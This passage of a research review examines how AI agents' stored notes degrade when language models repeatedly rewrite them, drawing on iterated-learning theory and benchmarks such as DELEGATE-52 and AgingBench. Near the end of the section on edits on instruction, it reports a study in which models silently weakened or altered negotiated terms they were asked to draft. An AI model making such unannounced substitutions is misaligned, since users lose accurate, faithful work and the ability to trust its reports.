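Strengthening a link moves its weight part of the way towards 1, and the confidence determines how far. At a confidence of 0.8, a weight of 0.5 rises to 0.9, and a second strengthening takes it to 0.98. If the minimum were 0.1, weakening the link once at the same confidence would reduce its weight from 0.5 to 0.18. Song and colleagues present the rule as protection against isolated or duplicate retrievals. It keeps weights within bounds, but a single confident decision can still move a weight most of the way to either bound.

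The weights affect which notes the agent finds next time. When the system follows links from one note to others, a link's weight makes up 40% of its score, and the rest comes from how well the link's description matches the question. Under the instructions for this step, the model may not delete links or modify the notes. REALM can merge notes when new information arrives, but the model is instructed to add a separate note if in doubt, because a wrong merge "may cause irreversible information loss".

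To measure the benefit, Song and colleagues ran REALM with and without the changes to links. With the changes, accuracy rose from 73.96% to 75.97% on LoCoMo, or about 31 of its 1,540 questions, and from 62.98% to 65.11% on LongMemEval. The order of the LoCoMo questions made little difference. The gain may be modest partly because the initial search already found about 85% of the evidence on LoCoMo before the system followed any links.

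The LongMemEval gain is harder to interpret. Each conversation in that benchmark has only one question, so REALM had no earlier use to learn from. Song and colleagues had language models write one to six practice questions for each conversation, based on the session that contained the answer. The result shows that practice on the right material helps, but ordinary use would also include many questions about other things.

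HiMem changes the text of its notes. To answer a question, it searches the notes first, and a language model judges whether they are enough. If they aren't, the system searches the episodes. If the episodes are enough, it extracts the relevant information and compares it with the existing notes. It saves unrelated information as a new note, updates an existing note with additional detail, and may delete a note that the new information contradicts.

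This procedure could repair the supplier agent's damaged note. If someone asked why deliveries were late in January, the agent would find only "Often late", check the stored emails and add the floods, so consulting the note would make it more accurate. But if someone asked whether the foundry was reliable, "Often late" would seem to answer the question, and the system would leave the note alone. It would also miss a wrong name, such as "Diana" for "Dana", because the model checks whether the notes answer the question, not whether they are true. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can persist if retrieval does not expose them, and warn that a model's mistaken judgement could add false information to the notes.

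The repairs raised the score of the notes alone on LoCoMo from 63.44 to 69.29. Most of the gain came from questions answerable from a single session, where the score rose by about ten points. The score fell by two points on questions that also required general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues do not appear to have used separate questions to trigger the repairs and to test them, so part of the gain may come from fitting the notes to the test questions. They report an improvement of only about 0.28% for the whole system, which can also search the episodes.

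Neither system fits the hypothesis that reading gradually distorts a note. REALM does not rewrite text after retrieval. HiMem changes a note only after a failed search, so a note that answers every question stays the same however often the agent uses it. Its repairs also draw on the episodes, so errors don't simply pass from one version to the next. A careless update could still damage the rest of a note.

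### The case for letting retrieval change memory

Orogat argues that read-only retrieval is a flaw. In one example, a user asks about a project deadline every week, but the system ignores this. When storage fills up, the system deletes the deadline because it is old and keeps a trivial remark about lunch. The next time the user asks, the agent can't answer. If each reading had raised the note's importance, the system would have kept the deadline.

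This is a good reason to record which notes an agent uses, but not a reason to rewrite them. Orogat's prototype, MemState, keeps old values when facts change, so a deadline of 15 March remains in the history after it moves to 20 April. Reading a piece of information raises its score, and disuse lowers it. As the score falls, the system compresses the information's history, then hides it, and finally archives the whole topic, which the user can still recover by asking for it explicitly. Reading therefore protects details in MemState, which is the reverse of the hypothesis.

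Orogat makes the stronger claim that a system with read-only retrieval cannot manage memory correctly. But the paper's conditions for correctness include that every retrieval changes the importance of what it finds, so the conclusion follows from the definition. A developer could serve much the same purpose by keeping a separate log of searches and using it to decide what to delete. Orogat also points out a risk in changing importance on every read. If two customers share a memory store, one customer's searches can move a topic up the other's results and so reveal what the first has been looking for.

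Some researchers would go further and have agents rewrite their notes when they retrieve them. Shu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceMem*, cite research on human reconsolidation to support the view that people rewrite a memory each time they retrieve it. They suggest that "memory rewriting upon retrieval" could help future agents learn what to prioritise and disregard, but they do not build or test such a system. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* also proposes using reconsolidation theory to guide how agents update their notes. The human evidence is too weak to support this argument, since many reminders leave a memory as stable as before and recall often strengthens it. An agent can also learn what to prioritise by counting how often it uses each note.

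A better reason to change the text is that using it can reveal a mistake or a gap, as in HiMem. The benefit still depends on having the original conversation to consult.

The published scores do not establish whether such changes keep notes accurate, because the benchmarks grade answers rather than the notes themselves. Orogat observes that a system that overwrites its history can still score well if its recent answers are correct. LoCoMo has an average of 154 questions per conversation, so REALM went through many rounds of changes to its links. But REALM answered each question only once, and those rounds never altered the notes, so its results do not measure the effects of repeated rewriting.

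HiMem does rewrite notes, but its overall score is a poor measure of their quality. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the notes and kept only the episodes, the score fell by about one point, from 80.71 to 79.63, so gradual damage to some of the notes would barely change it. Orogat proposes a test of 500 conversational turns that would check the stored values and their history as well as the answers.

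## Repeated rewriting of a text: the mathematics and the tests

An agent can rewrite a note dozens of times before anyone compares it with the original record. Simple probability shows how small losses could build up over those rewrites and what the note would eventually contain. Researchers have also had language models rewrite the same texts up to 100 times, which makes it possible to check the calculations.

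### Details that disappear

Suppose that a detail in a note has a probability $p$ of surviving each rewrite, and that once it has gone it never comes back. After $n$ rewrites, the probability that it is still there is

$$P(n) = p^n$$

If $p$ is 0.98, a note keeps about 90% of its details after five rewrites and 36% after 50. If an agent rewrites a note every time it reads one, a supplier note it has opened 50 times will therefore keep far fewer details than one of the same age that it has opened five times. The notes the agent reads most often lose the most detail, as the hypothesis predicts.

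The damage is hard to notice from one version to the next. A note with ten details loses one about every five rewrites, so most new versions keep every detail of the previous one. But if the losses are independent, the chance that all ten details survive five rewrites is only 36%.

An agent that works from the emails each time avoids this build-up. Each version will lack about 2% of the details, whether it is the first or the fiftieth, and a detail missing from one version will probably be in the next.

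The formula depends on the number of rewrites, and many systems rarely rewrite a note after reading it. If one read in ten leads to a rewrite, a detail survives each read with probability 0.998, and 50 reads do about as much damage as five reads that each lead to a rewrite.

### Details that become typical

A rewrite can also replace an unusual detail with a more common one. Suppose the foundry gives the manufacturer 45 days to pay its invoices, while most suppliers give 30. In each rewrite, "45 days" has a 5% chance of becoming "30 days". The opposite mistake is rarer, because the usual figure gives a model less reason to change it, so "30 days" becomes "45 days" with a probability of only 1%. If $x_n$ is the probability that the note says 45 days after $n$ rewrites, then

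$$x_{n+1} = 0.95\,x_n + 0.01\,(1 - x_n) = 0.01 + 0.94\,x_n$$

This probability stops changing when it reaches 0.01/0.06, or 1/6. Each rewrite closes 6% of the remaining gap:

$$x_n = \tfrac{1}{6} + 0.94^n\left(x_0 - \tfrac{1}{6}\right)$$

A note that starts out correct ($x_0 = 1$) still has a 78% chance of saying 45 days after five rewrites, but only a 20% chance after 50. If a second foundry really does give 30 days, its note starts at $x_0 = 0$ and has a 16% chance of wrongly saying 45 after 50 rewrites. The two chances are so close that someone who reads "45 days" in either note at that point learns almost nothing about that foundry.

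The notes in this model increasingly describe a typical supplier, but they stay the same length and look complete, unlike the notes in the first model, which gradually lose content.

### Learners who pass on what they expect

The same arithmetic appears in a theory of how languages change. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed chains of learners, each of whom learns a language from the previous learner's sentences and then produces sentences for the next. Every learner starts with the same prior, a probability for each possible language before hearing anything. The learner uses the sentences to update these probabilities, giving a posterior, and then picks a language at random according to the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chain converges to the prior, meaning that as the chain grows, the chance that a learner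 picks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whichever language came first.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose that at some point in the chain the probability of each language $h$ already equals its prior, $p(h)$. A speaker of $h$ produces the sentences $d$ with probability $p(d \mid h)$, and the next learner then picks language $h'$ with posterior probability $p(h' \mid d)$. Overall, the next learner ends up with $h'$ with probability

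$$\sum_d p(h' \mid d) \sum_h p(d \mid h)\,p(h) = \sum_d p(h' \mid d)\,p(d) = p(h')$$

which is the prior again. A chain that can get from any language to any other, and does not fall into a fixed cycle, approaches this distribution from any starting point.

The invoice example fits the theory if the model expects one supplier in six to give 45 days and the rest to give 30. Suppose that the old wording leaves the period unclear in 6% of rewrites, and that the model then writes 45 days one time in six and 30 days otherwise. Each rewrite would change a 45-day note to 30 days with probability 0.06 × 5/6, or 5%, and a 30-day note to 45 days with probability 0.06 × 1/6, or 1%. Clearer wording would lower the 6% and slow the drift, but the share of notes that say 45 days would still settle at one in six. Griffiths and Kalish had already shown, in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated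 Learning*, that the information each learner receives determines how fast the process converges.

Kalish (2007) confirmed the prediction in an experiment where each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Bartlett's chains of readers had also made the folk tale he gave them more like what they found familiar.

The result assumes that every learner has the same prior, a correct idea of how the previous learner produced the sentences, and no other source of information. It also assumes that each learner chooses at random from the posterior. A learner who always picked the most probable answer would write "30 days" whenever the wording was unclear, and the 45 days would eventually disappear. Language models that run with little randomness may behave more like this learner.

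Even occasional access to the original makes the note much more likely to be correct. If the agent restores the correct figure of 45 days from the emails in one rewrite out of ten, the long-run probability that the note contains that figure rises from 17% to 71%.

### A lorry, a bus and an explosion

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025) tested whether errors accumulate when a language model repeatedly processes its own output. Models translated short passages from books, film scripts and BBC news into another language and back into English, 100 times in a row. After each round trip, the researchers compared the English text with the original.

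One news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two round trips through Thai, the load was a single slab and the car was only damaged. After ten, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock had fallen off it. After 50, the bus was getting $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it, and there had been an explosion. After 100, the explosion remained, but the compensation went to a small car.

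The figure of 50,000 remained in the text to the end, but what it referred to changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. A check for the number alone would have missed this. Once errors appeared, they persisted, as "Diana" would in the supplier note. Not all of them fit the idea of drift towards the typical. "Bus" may be a more common word than "lorry" in translated text, but an explosion is an unusual thing to add to a traffic report.

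Mohamed and colleagues measured accuracy by splitting each text into individual facts and having another model check each one against the original. For news translated by Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, accuracy fell more than four times as steeply through Thai as through French. This measure penalises false statements but not omissions, so a text that had shrunk to one true sentence would score perfectly.

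Much of the damage in these chains comes from the difficulty of translating into and out of Thai, and an agent tidying an English note does not have to translate. The models were also small, even for 2025. Mohamed and colleagues found that less randomness and stricter instructions reduced the distortion but did not prevent it.

### Where repeated rewriting leads

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied where the chains end up. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, they passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps, using six models and three tasks, with five chains for each combination of text, task and model. The tasks were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write something new inspired by it, and to continue it. At each step, they measured how long, difficult, positive and toxic (rude or disrespectful) the text was.

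They then fitted a straight line that predicted the value of each property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

$$v_{\text{end}} = I + s\,v_{\text{start}}$$

Differences between the starting texts persist in full if the slope $s$ is 1 and disappear if it is 0. For slopes in between, repeated chains would approach the value $I/(1-s)$, which Perez and colleagues call an attractor with strength $1-s$. The two-state model follows the same equation. Its slope is 0.94 for one rewrite and about 0.05 for 50, so its attractor has a strength of about 0.95 over a chain of 50 rewrites.

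Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but their strength varied. Toxicity fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Positivity stayed close to its original range when the models rephrased the text, and shifted more when they had more freedom. GPT-3.5 tended to make texts shorter, and GPT-4o mini made them longer. Continuing a text produced the strongest attraction and rephrasing the weakest, which suggests that the exact instruction matters a lot. A model told to "tidy up this note" has more freedom to change it than one told to preserve its meaning.

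The attractors resemble the priors in Griffiths and Kalish's theory, but Perez and colleagues avoid calling them that, because a language model may not have priors in the way a person does. The attractors' properties describe the style of a text more than its content. A note could keep its length and tone but misstate the discount. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) points out that earlier experiments with chains of language models did not measure whether knowledge needed for a task survived.

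Making a claim sound more certain is one change of style that does affect the facts. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that texts became more certain on average over five successive rewrites, because the model kept working from its own output. The effect was strong and steady in Claude 4.5 Haiku and weak in GPT-5.4 nano, though it still went in one direction. In one set of 800 comparisons, GPT-5.4 nano made 7.2% of the texts more certain and none less certain. The supplier note changed in the same way when "some late deliveries" became "often late".

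*Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes experiments in which people read either an original text or a version that had passed through a chain of 100 steps between models. It concludes that these chains filter information in ways that readers may miss or even prefer.

### Chains that go round in circles

Repeated rewriting can make a text alternate between versions instead of taking it further and further from its starting point. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row and found that the wording tended to alternate between two versions. One original sentence said that the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, stopped 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". GPT-4o mini's seventh paraphrase used "dominating the minority" instead, its eighth used "overpowering", and its ninth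 returned to "dominating".

Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, adjusted for length, and converted the average into a score where 1 means the two are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.81, and Llama 3 70B, one of the least regular models, scored 0.60. The pattern persisted when they switched models or prompts between rounds. It also appeared, with a score of 0.86, when models polished a text, which is close to what the supplier agent does each morning.

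A likely reason is that paraphrasing requires the model to change something. If it usually replaces "dominating" with "overpowering" and "overpowering" with "dominating", it will alternate between the two. The input never includes the version from two rounds earlier, so the model cannot be copying it. As with the objects on the grid, two versions can resemble each other because the same tendencies produced both.

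Once a note settles into a cycle between two wordings, further rewrites lose nothing more. The formula $p^n$ no longer applies, because it requires the risk to be the same at every rewrite. Wang and colleagues also found that the models with the most regular cycles tended to preserve more of the meaning.

When repeated rewriting settles into a cycle, the original text may keep returning or part of it may be lost, depending on the changes made before the cycle begins. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example that starts with the sentence "We begin with a prologue." Qwen2.5 7B changed "begin" to "start" and back again, so the original returned every second round. Llama 3.1 8B dropped the "we" in its first rewrite and did not restore it, alternating between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins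 with a prologue".

These cycles appeared when the models always chose the most probable next word. When Geng and colleagues allowed some randomness, the models kept producing new sentences for much longer, often throughout the 50 rounds. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly, although individual sentences within them did. Wang and colleagues also allowed randomness, but they generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable, which would encourage cycles.

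Geng and colleagues also explain why a chain of rewrites doesn't have to have a single end point. In the invoice example, either figure can turn into the other, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. If a model has several separate cycles that a text cannot leave, the original wording determines which one the text enters, so some information about the original survives indefinitely.

### Ten round trips through a document

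Most of these experiments used single sentences or short passages. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that researchers at Microsoft published in April 2026, uses longer documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The researchers asked 19 models to make a series of reversible edits. For example, a model might split a list of expenses into categories and then, in a separate session, merge them again. If it makes no mistakes, the second edit restores the original document.

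With this design, experts don't have to write a correct answer for every edit. After each round trip, software written for that type of document compares the result with the original, for example by checking the entries in a ledger. The model receives only the current document, the instruction and some irrelevant files, so an error in one round trip carries over to the next.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip, or about 97% per edit, and 71.5% after ten round trips. If it had lost the same proportion on each round trip, it would have scored about 56% after ten (0.943 to the tenth power). The strongest models in the test, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

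Scores were much higher on shorter documents. In a separate test in five fields, without the irrelevant files, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% after ten round trips on documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Most notes on a single supplier would be shorter than 1,000 tokens. Letting GPT-5.4 work as an agent, with tools for running code and writing files, lowered its score after ten round trips from 71.5% to 68.3%.

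The type of error changed as models improved. Missing content accounted for about 70% of the damage by weaker models such as GPT-4o, but about a quarter of the damage by the Claude 4.6 models. The rest was content that was present but wrong. In Schacter's terms, the better models made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them were errors of commission.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) describes the benchmark as a stress test and reports that strong models damaged 19–34% of the content over the full series, but less than 1% on average in Python code. The paper also notes that commercial products can reduce the damage by checking the model's work between steps, which the experiment did not do.

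### Why the loss slows down

Repeated edits are part of the reason GPT-5.4 did better than a constant rate of loss would predict. Each document came with only five to ten different edits, and the researchers reused them once the model had done them all. To measure the effect, they had models repeat a single edit for all ten round trips. In this smaller test, GPT-5.4's score fell from 94.0% after the first round trip to 87.1% after the tenth, compared with a fall from 94.7% to 66.9% when it worked through different edits. An edit causes most of its damage early, perhaps because the document settles into a form that the model can convert back and forth reliably, much like the cycles in paraphrasing.

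The supplier agent does the same kind of tidying every morning, so the repeated edit may be the better comparison. Even when the edit was repeated, the document kept losing content after the first round trip.

Reusing edits cannot fully explain why the loss slowed down, because it slowed before any edit was repeated. The first five round trips always used different edits, and GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first but only 3.2% of what was left in the fifth.

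Some content may simply be more fragile. Suppose that a fifth of the details in a document have a 75% chance of surviving each round trip, while the rest have a 99% chance. The fragile details disappear early, and what remains is mostly robust. No detail becomes any safer, but the average loss falls. These invented figures come fairly close to the real scores:

| Round trips | GPT-5.4 | Same loss each time | Fragile and robust details |
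|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.2% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 83.9% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 79.4% | 74.6% | 80.8% |
| 7 | 74.6% | 66.3% | 77.2% |
| 10 | 71.5% | 55.6% | 73.5% |

The close match does not prove that this is the cause, since other mixtures would fit as well. But there is independent evidence that some content is more fragile. The models did better on code and repetitive records than on ordinary prose, which makes up most agents' notes.

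The damage was also concentrated in a few bad edits. About 81% of GPT-5.4's losses came from round trips in which the score dropped by at least ten points, and 45% of its runs had no such drop in ten round trips. The smooth average therefore combines nearly intact documents with badly damaged ones. Among runs that had not yet had such a drop, the risk of one fell from 14% in the first round trip to about 4% in the tenth. Both explanations predict this decline, because by the later round trips the vulnerable documents would have failed already and the model would be repeating edits it had previously managed.

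When the researchers extended the series to 50 round trips, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7%. A constant rate of loss would have left 5%, so the loss had slowed, but the score had not levelled off.

### Edits on instruction

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the model to change the text at every step. The results therefore estimate the damage per rewrite, but they don't measure how often reading a note leads an agent to rewrite it unprompted.

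The tasks also differ from maintaining notes. A translation or a reversible edit should preserve everything, so any loss is a mistake. A model that summarises a note has to leave something out, so it may lose details faster than the DELEGATE-52 results suggest, even if it follows its instructions perfectly.

Models are improving quickly. After ten round trips, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 14.7%, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. The published scores do not cover newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which may well do better.

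Newer models can still change content without saying so. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 business writing tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 43% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, compared with an average of about 6% for the other 13 models. These were single drafts, so the experiment does not show whether such changes would accumulate. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models on 65 of their changes, the models acknowledged in about three-quarters of cases that they had substituted their own judgement.

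## Tests of agents whose notes are rewritten over time

A working agent learns new things between updates to its notes, unlike the models in the experiments on repeated rewriting, so each update could improve the notes as well as damage them. Four studies from 2026 followed notes that language models kept updating. The trigger for the updates was different in each study.

### Lessons from solved puzzles

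Dylan Zhang, Yanshan Lin and colleagues published *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* in May 2026 and later revised it. The paper mostly concerns notes that hold lessons rather than facts. Its main experiments use puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. A model sees pairs of coloured grids and writes a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In every puzzle, the program must select certain shapes, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, and change them, for example by recolouring them. The model keeps a file of strategies and reads it when solving puzzles.

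The best-known experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The researchers gave the model the correct solutions, so it had nothing false to learn from. In the streamed condition, the model updated its notes after each puzzle, using its existing notes and the new solution. In the one-pass condition, it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once. The model then retried the 19 puzzles with its notes in view.

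After ten rounds of streamed updates, GPT-5.4 solved 10 of the 19 puzzles (53%). With the one-pass notes, it solved 18 or 19, even after 50 rounds of refreshing them. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles the model failed, but the body and the figure show that this is about the share it solved.) Since the one-pass notes also went through many rounds, the number of rewrites cannot fully explain the difference. The one-pass model had all the solutions to work from, much like an agent that returns to the emails whenever it updates its supplier note.

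The contrast was weaker when the researchers ran the experiment ten times. The streamed notes gave an average score of 55.8% and the one-pass notes 70.0%. The gap of 14 points is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the one-pass notes no longer came close to 100%. One reason may be that the researchers had picked puzzles the model had already solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once can fail it the next time. They also tested a wider set of 33 puzzles, which GPT-5.4 had solved without notes in at least half of ten runs:

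| Notes | Average share solved in a run | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds of updates | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

On these puzzles, the average score fell by 20 percentage points after ten rounds of updates, less than half the fall in the original experiment. After one round the average had barely changed, but the model failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs. The notes may have made it more consistent, so that it kept trying the same wrong approach instead of occasionally finding the right one.

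Other tasks gave similar results. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, streamed notes scored 17 to 38 points lower than notes a model wrote from the same records in one pass. Starting with good notes did not prevent the decline. When GPT-5.4 wrote the first version and a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, made the updates, the notes became less useful to all three models that used them.

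### An early gain that fades

Updating the notes often helps at first but later does harm. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple science experiments, the agent's score rose for about 20 updates and then declined until the 100th, sometimes to below its score without notes. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded 64% of the time with notes based on eight examples but only 20% of the time with notes based on 128, which was no better than without notes.

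Newer models followed the same pattern. The researchers ran four of them in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and let them inspect, revise and delete their notes as they saw fit while working through a long series of puzzles:

| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
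| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The test had 50 puzzles, so GPT-5.5's fall from 80% to 68% is a difference of six puzzles. Measuring the falls from each model's best score also exaggerates them somewhat, because the best of several scores usually includes some luck. Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them. But experience after step 128 didn't help any of the four models, which had all reached their best score by then and did worse at step 400.

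The same caution applies to a comparison of seven published memory systems, including Mem0 and Dynamic Cheatsheet. Each fell from its best score in at least one setting, but a fall measured this way can never be negative, so declines of one or two points mean little. Some declines were much larger. ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of advice, lost 50 points with GPT-5.4-mini on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps.

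The drop in accuracy seems to come from misleading notes rather than from the longer prompts that longer notes create. When the researchers padded prompts with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points. An automatic search for better instructions raised GPT-5.4's score with damaged notes from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best instructions were to treat the notes as a tentative hint and ignore them if they conflicted with the model's own reasoning. Warnings help misled witnesses in much the same way, and in both cases some of the original ability was still there.

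### What happens to the lessons

The paper's project page traces one strategy for puzzles in which the solver must recolour the largest object. GPT-5-mini's first version gives maximum size as an example of what to look for. By round 50, the strategy is to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which could be almost anything. The advice is still correct, but it no longer mentions size, which is the detail a solver needs.

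Other notes ended up with advice that did not belong in them. When the researchers required a merge at every update, GPT-5.4's strategy for shapes inside a frame came to include steps from two unrelated kinds of puzzle. In ScienceWorld, one note recommended a lighter, a fire or an oven for changing the state of a substance, although many such tasks call for cooling. The researchers also compared notes on one ScienceWorld task at a time with notes that the model kept merging across 15 tasks. According to another model's ratings, overgeneralised entries built up about five times as fast in the merged notes, and useless entries about 20 times as fast.

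According to the project page, each rewrite is a sample of what the model expects a good lesson to look like, so the notes drift towards those expectations. This is close to what Griffiths and Kalish proved for chains of learners. Some notes fit this explanation well, such as a supposed strategy that only gave a reminder to copy a grid before changing it, which is good programming practice but doesn't help solve the puzzle. But the researchers did not measure the model's expectations separately, so these examples illustrate the explanation without testing it.

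### Editing old notes or copying their mistakes

A streamed update could do harm in several ways. The model could lose information when it first turns a solution into a lesson, let mistakes in earlier notes influence new ones, or damage a good note by editing it. To separate these causes, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order but restricted what it could see or do at each update. It had to update its notes after every puzzle. After 400 puzzles, they tested it on new ones:

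| What the model could do at each update | Score |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier notes in place | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Without any notes or records, the model scored 38.6%.

Banning in-place rewriting raised the score by 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier notes as well raised it by another 20. These scores suggest that seeing earlier notes does more damage than in-place rewriting, which the paper calls the most damaging single component. A model that sees its earlier notes apparently writes new ones to match, so a mistake can spread even if the model never edits a note. An append-only file would preserve the supplier agent's sentence about the January floods, but once one entry said "often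 late", later entries might repeat it.

This is good evidence that mistakes in earlier notes can carry over into new ones, at least when updates are frequent. When the model took in eight puzzles at a time, it made 50 updates instead of 400, and hiding the earlier notes no longer helped. After 200 puzzles, the score was 56% with the notes hidden and 58% with them visible. The researchers suggest that earlier notes also help by showing the model where new material belongs. With these larger batches, banning in-place rewriting still raised the final score by about eight points.

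The smaller differences are uncertain. The researchers appear to have run each restricted version only once, while the scores for in-place rewriting and raw records are averages of ten runs. The in-place rewriting scores had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so a gain of that size could easily be due to chance.

The model scored 14 points higher when it could add and delete notes than when it could only add them, perhaps because a deleted bad note can't mislead the solver or influence later notes. Hiding the earlier notes from the model gave an even higher score, but this design is impractical because a model that can't see its notes can't avoid duplicating them. With the larger batches, it produced nearly five times as many notes, which eventually overran the context window.

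The first step, turning a solution into a lesson, may also do less damage than the table suggests. The raw records that scored 76.6% were solutions written in code. Records in ordinary language scored 70.4%, almost the same as lessons the model wrote without seeing its earlier ones. Most of the remaining gap could therefore come from replacing code with words.

The researchers also directly varied the number of updates made from the same 400 puzzles. The model scored 43.2% after 400 updates, 47.8% after 50 and 59.0% after about 13. Fewer rewrites led to higher scores, as the survival formula would predict. However, a model that sees 32 puzzles at once can also compare them and group similar ones, which the formula leaves out.

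### A notebook that lost 86 notes

Puzzle scores measure distortion only indirectly, because a lesson can be true and still be useless. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, AgingBench, checks individual facts instead. In its main tests, an agent has 50 simulated conversation sessions with a user, and its memory is updated at the end of each one. At ten checkpoints, the agent answers questions, and software checks whether the stored text still contains the right answer.

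Three of the ten memory systems keep the whole memory in the prompt and have the model revise it. The table gives the share of facts missing from each after 50 sessions, including facts that the model never wrote down:

| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook of separate notes | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
| Summary, rewritten after every session | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
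| Summary of older sessions, plus the latest in full | 88% | 97% | 30% | 88% |

A simple search over the raw conversations lost nothing from storage, though it often failed to find the right passage.

The notebook is most like the supplier agent's file. After each session, the model can add, rewrite or delete notes, and the instructions set no length limit. Claude Haiku 5.5 updated such a notebook 50 times and lost about 1% of the facts, so repeated updates do not necessarily destroy a record. The summaries did much worse, partly because they were normally limited to 2% of the length of the conversations they covered.

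Claude Haiku 5.5 lost far more facts than its predecessor in both kinds of summary, so newer models did not always preserve more. When a different model took over a memory at session 30, the losses tended to move towards the new model's. In the worst case, the share of early facts kept in a summary begun by Claude Haiku 4.5 was 64 percentage points lower than it would have been without the switch.

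Zhu and colleagues tracked one fact in GPT-4o mini's notes. In session 4, the user mentioned being loyal to VelvetEssence, an invented skincare brand, and the agent recorded it as the user's "preferred store". At session 8, the agent could still name the brand when asked which cosmetics the user liked. Then the user mentioned a neighbour's enthusiasm for MoonAura cosmetics, and from session 12 the agent answered "MoonAura", although the note about VelvetEssence was still there. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five, and the fact was gone. By session 40, the agent was answering with the favourite brand of the user's college roommate.

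Very little of this was gradual. The model turned the brand into a store when it first wrote the note, and the MoonAura answer came from interference between similar notes. The loss happened in one update. In DELEGATE-52, too, a few bad edits caused most of the damage.

GPT-6 Luna's summary lost the same fact in a different way, because of a word limit. At session 8 it contained the words "Loyal to skincare brand VelvetEssence", and at session 30, after more than 20 rewrites, only the "to" was missing. But the line had moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. Every rewrite over the next five sessions exceeded the limit, so the software cut off the end, and the line disappeared.

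### Plans that become events

A memory can also survive with the wrong date, or turn an intention into something that has happened. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, had models extract memories from long conversations and then consolidate them, in the sense of merging and rewriting, over several rounds. The researchers themselves triggered each round. They measured how often a memory changed when an event was supposed to happen, or whether it was planned, uncertain or done:

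| Model and type of change | At extraction | By round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, time of the event | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma, planned, uncertain or done | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen, time of the event | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen, planned, uncertain or done | 12.0% | 92.6% |

If these were the same memories throughout, and no change was ever reversed, Gemma would have altered about 24% of the remaining correct times in each round and Qwen about 44%. Both rates are much higher than those in DELEGATE-52. But Liu and Zhao describe the trend as "descriptive rather than causal", because the set of memories, the models' settings and the range of evidence cited also varied between rounds. Merging could also account for part of the trend, since a sentence that combines three events cannot easily keep three dates.

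Many memories were wrong before any later rewriting. In a separate check of 400 memories as models had first written them, about a fifth still lacked adequate support after a wider search of the earlier conversation. Some combined separate details from the conversation into a false claim. In one conversation, a woman hopes to start a sports academy and, separately, has supportive friends, but the memory says that she is actively building the academy with their support. In another, a man has played the piano for about four months and is now learning the violin, but the memory attributes the four months to the violin.

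Such errors matter because models tend to rely on what is in memory. Liu and Zhao gave three models either a correct memory or a distorted one and kept the rest of the prompt the same. On questions that the distortion affected, the failure rate was 84 to 93 percentage points higher with the distorted memory.

### Ten nights of rewriting

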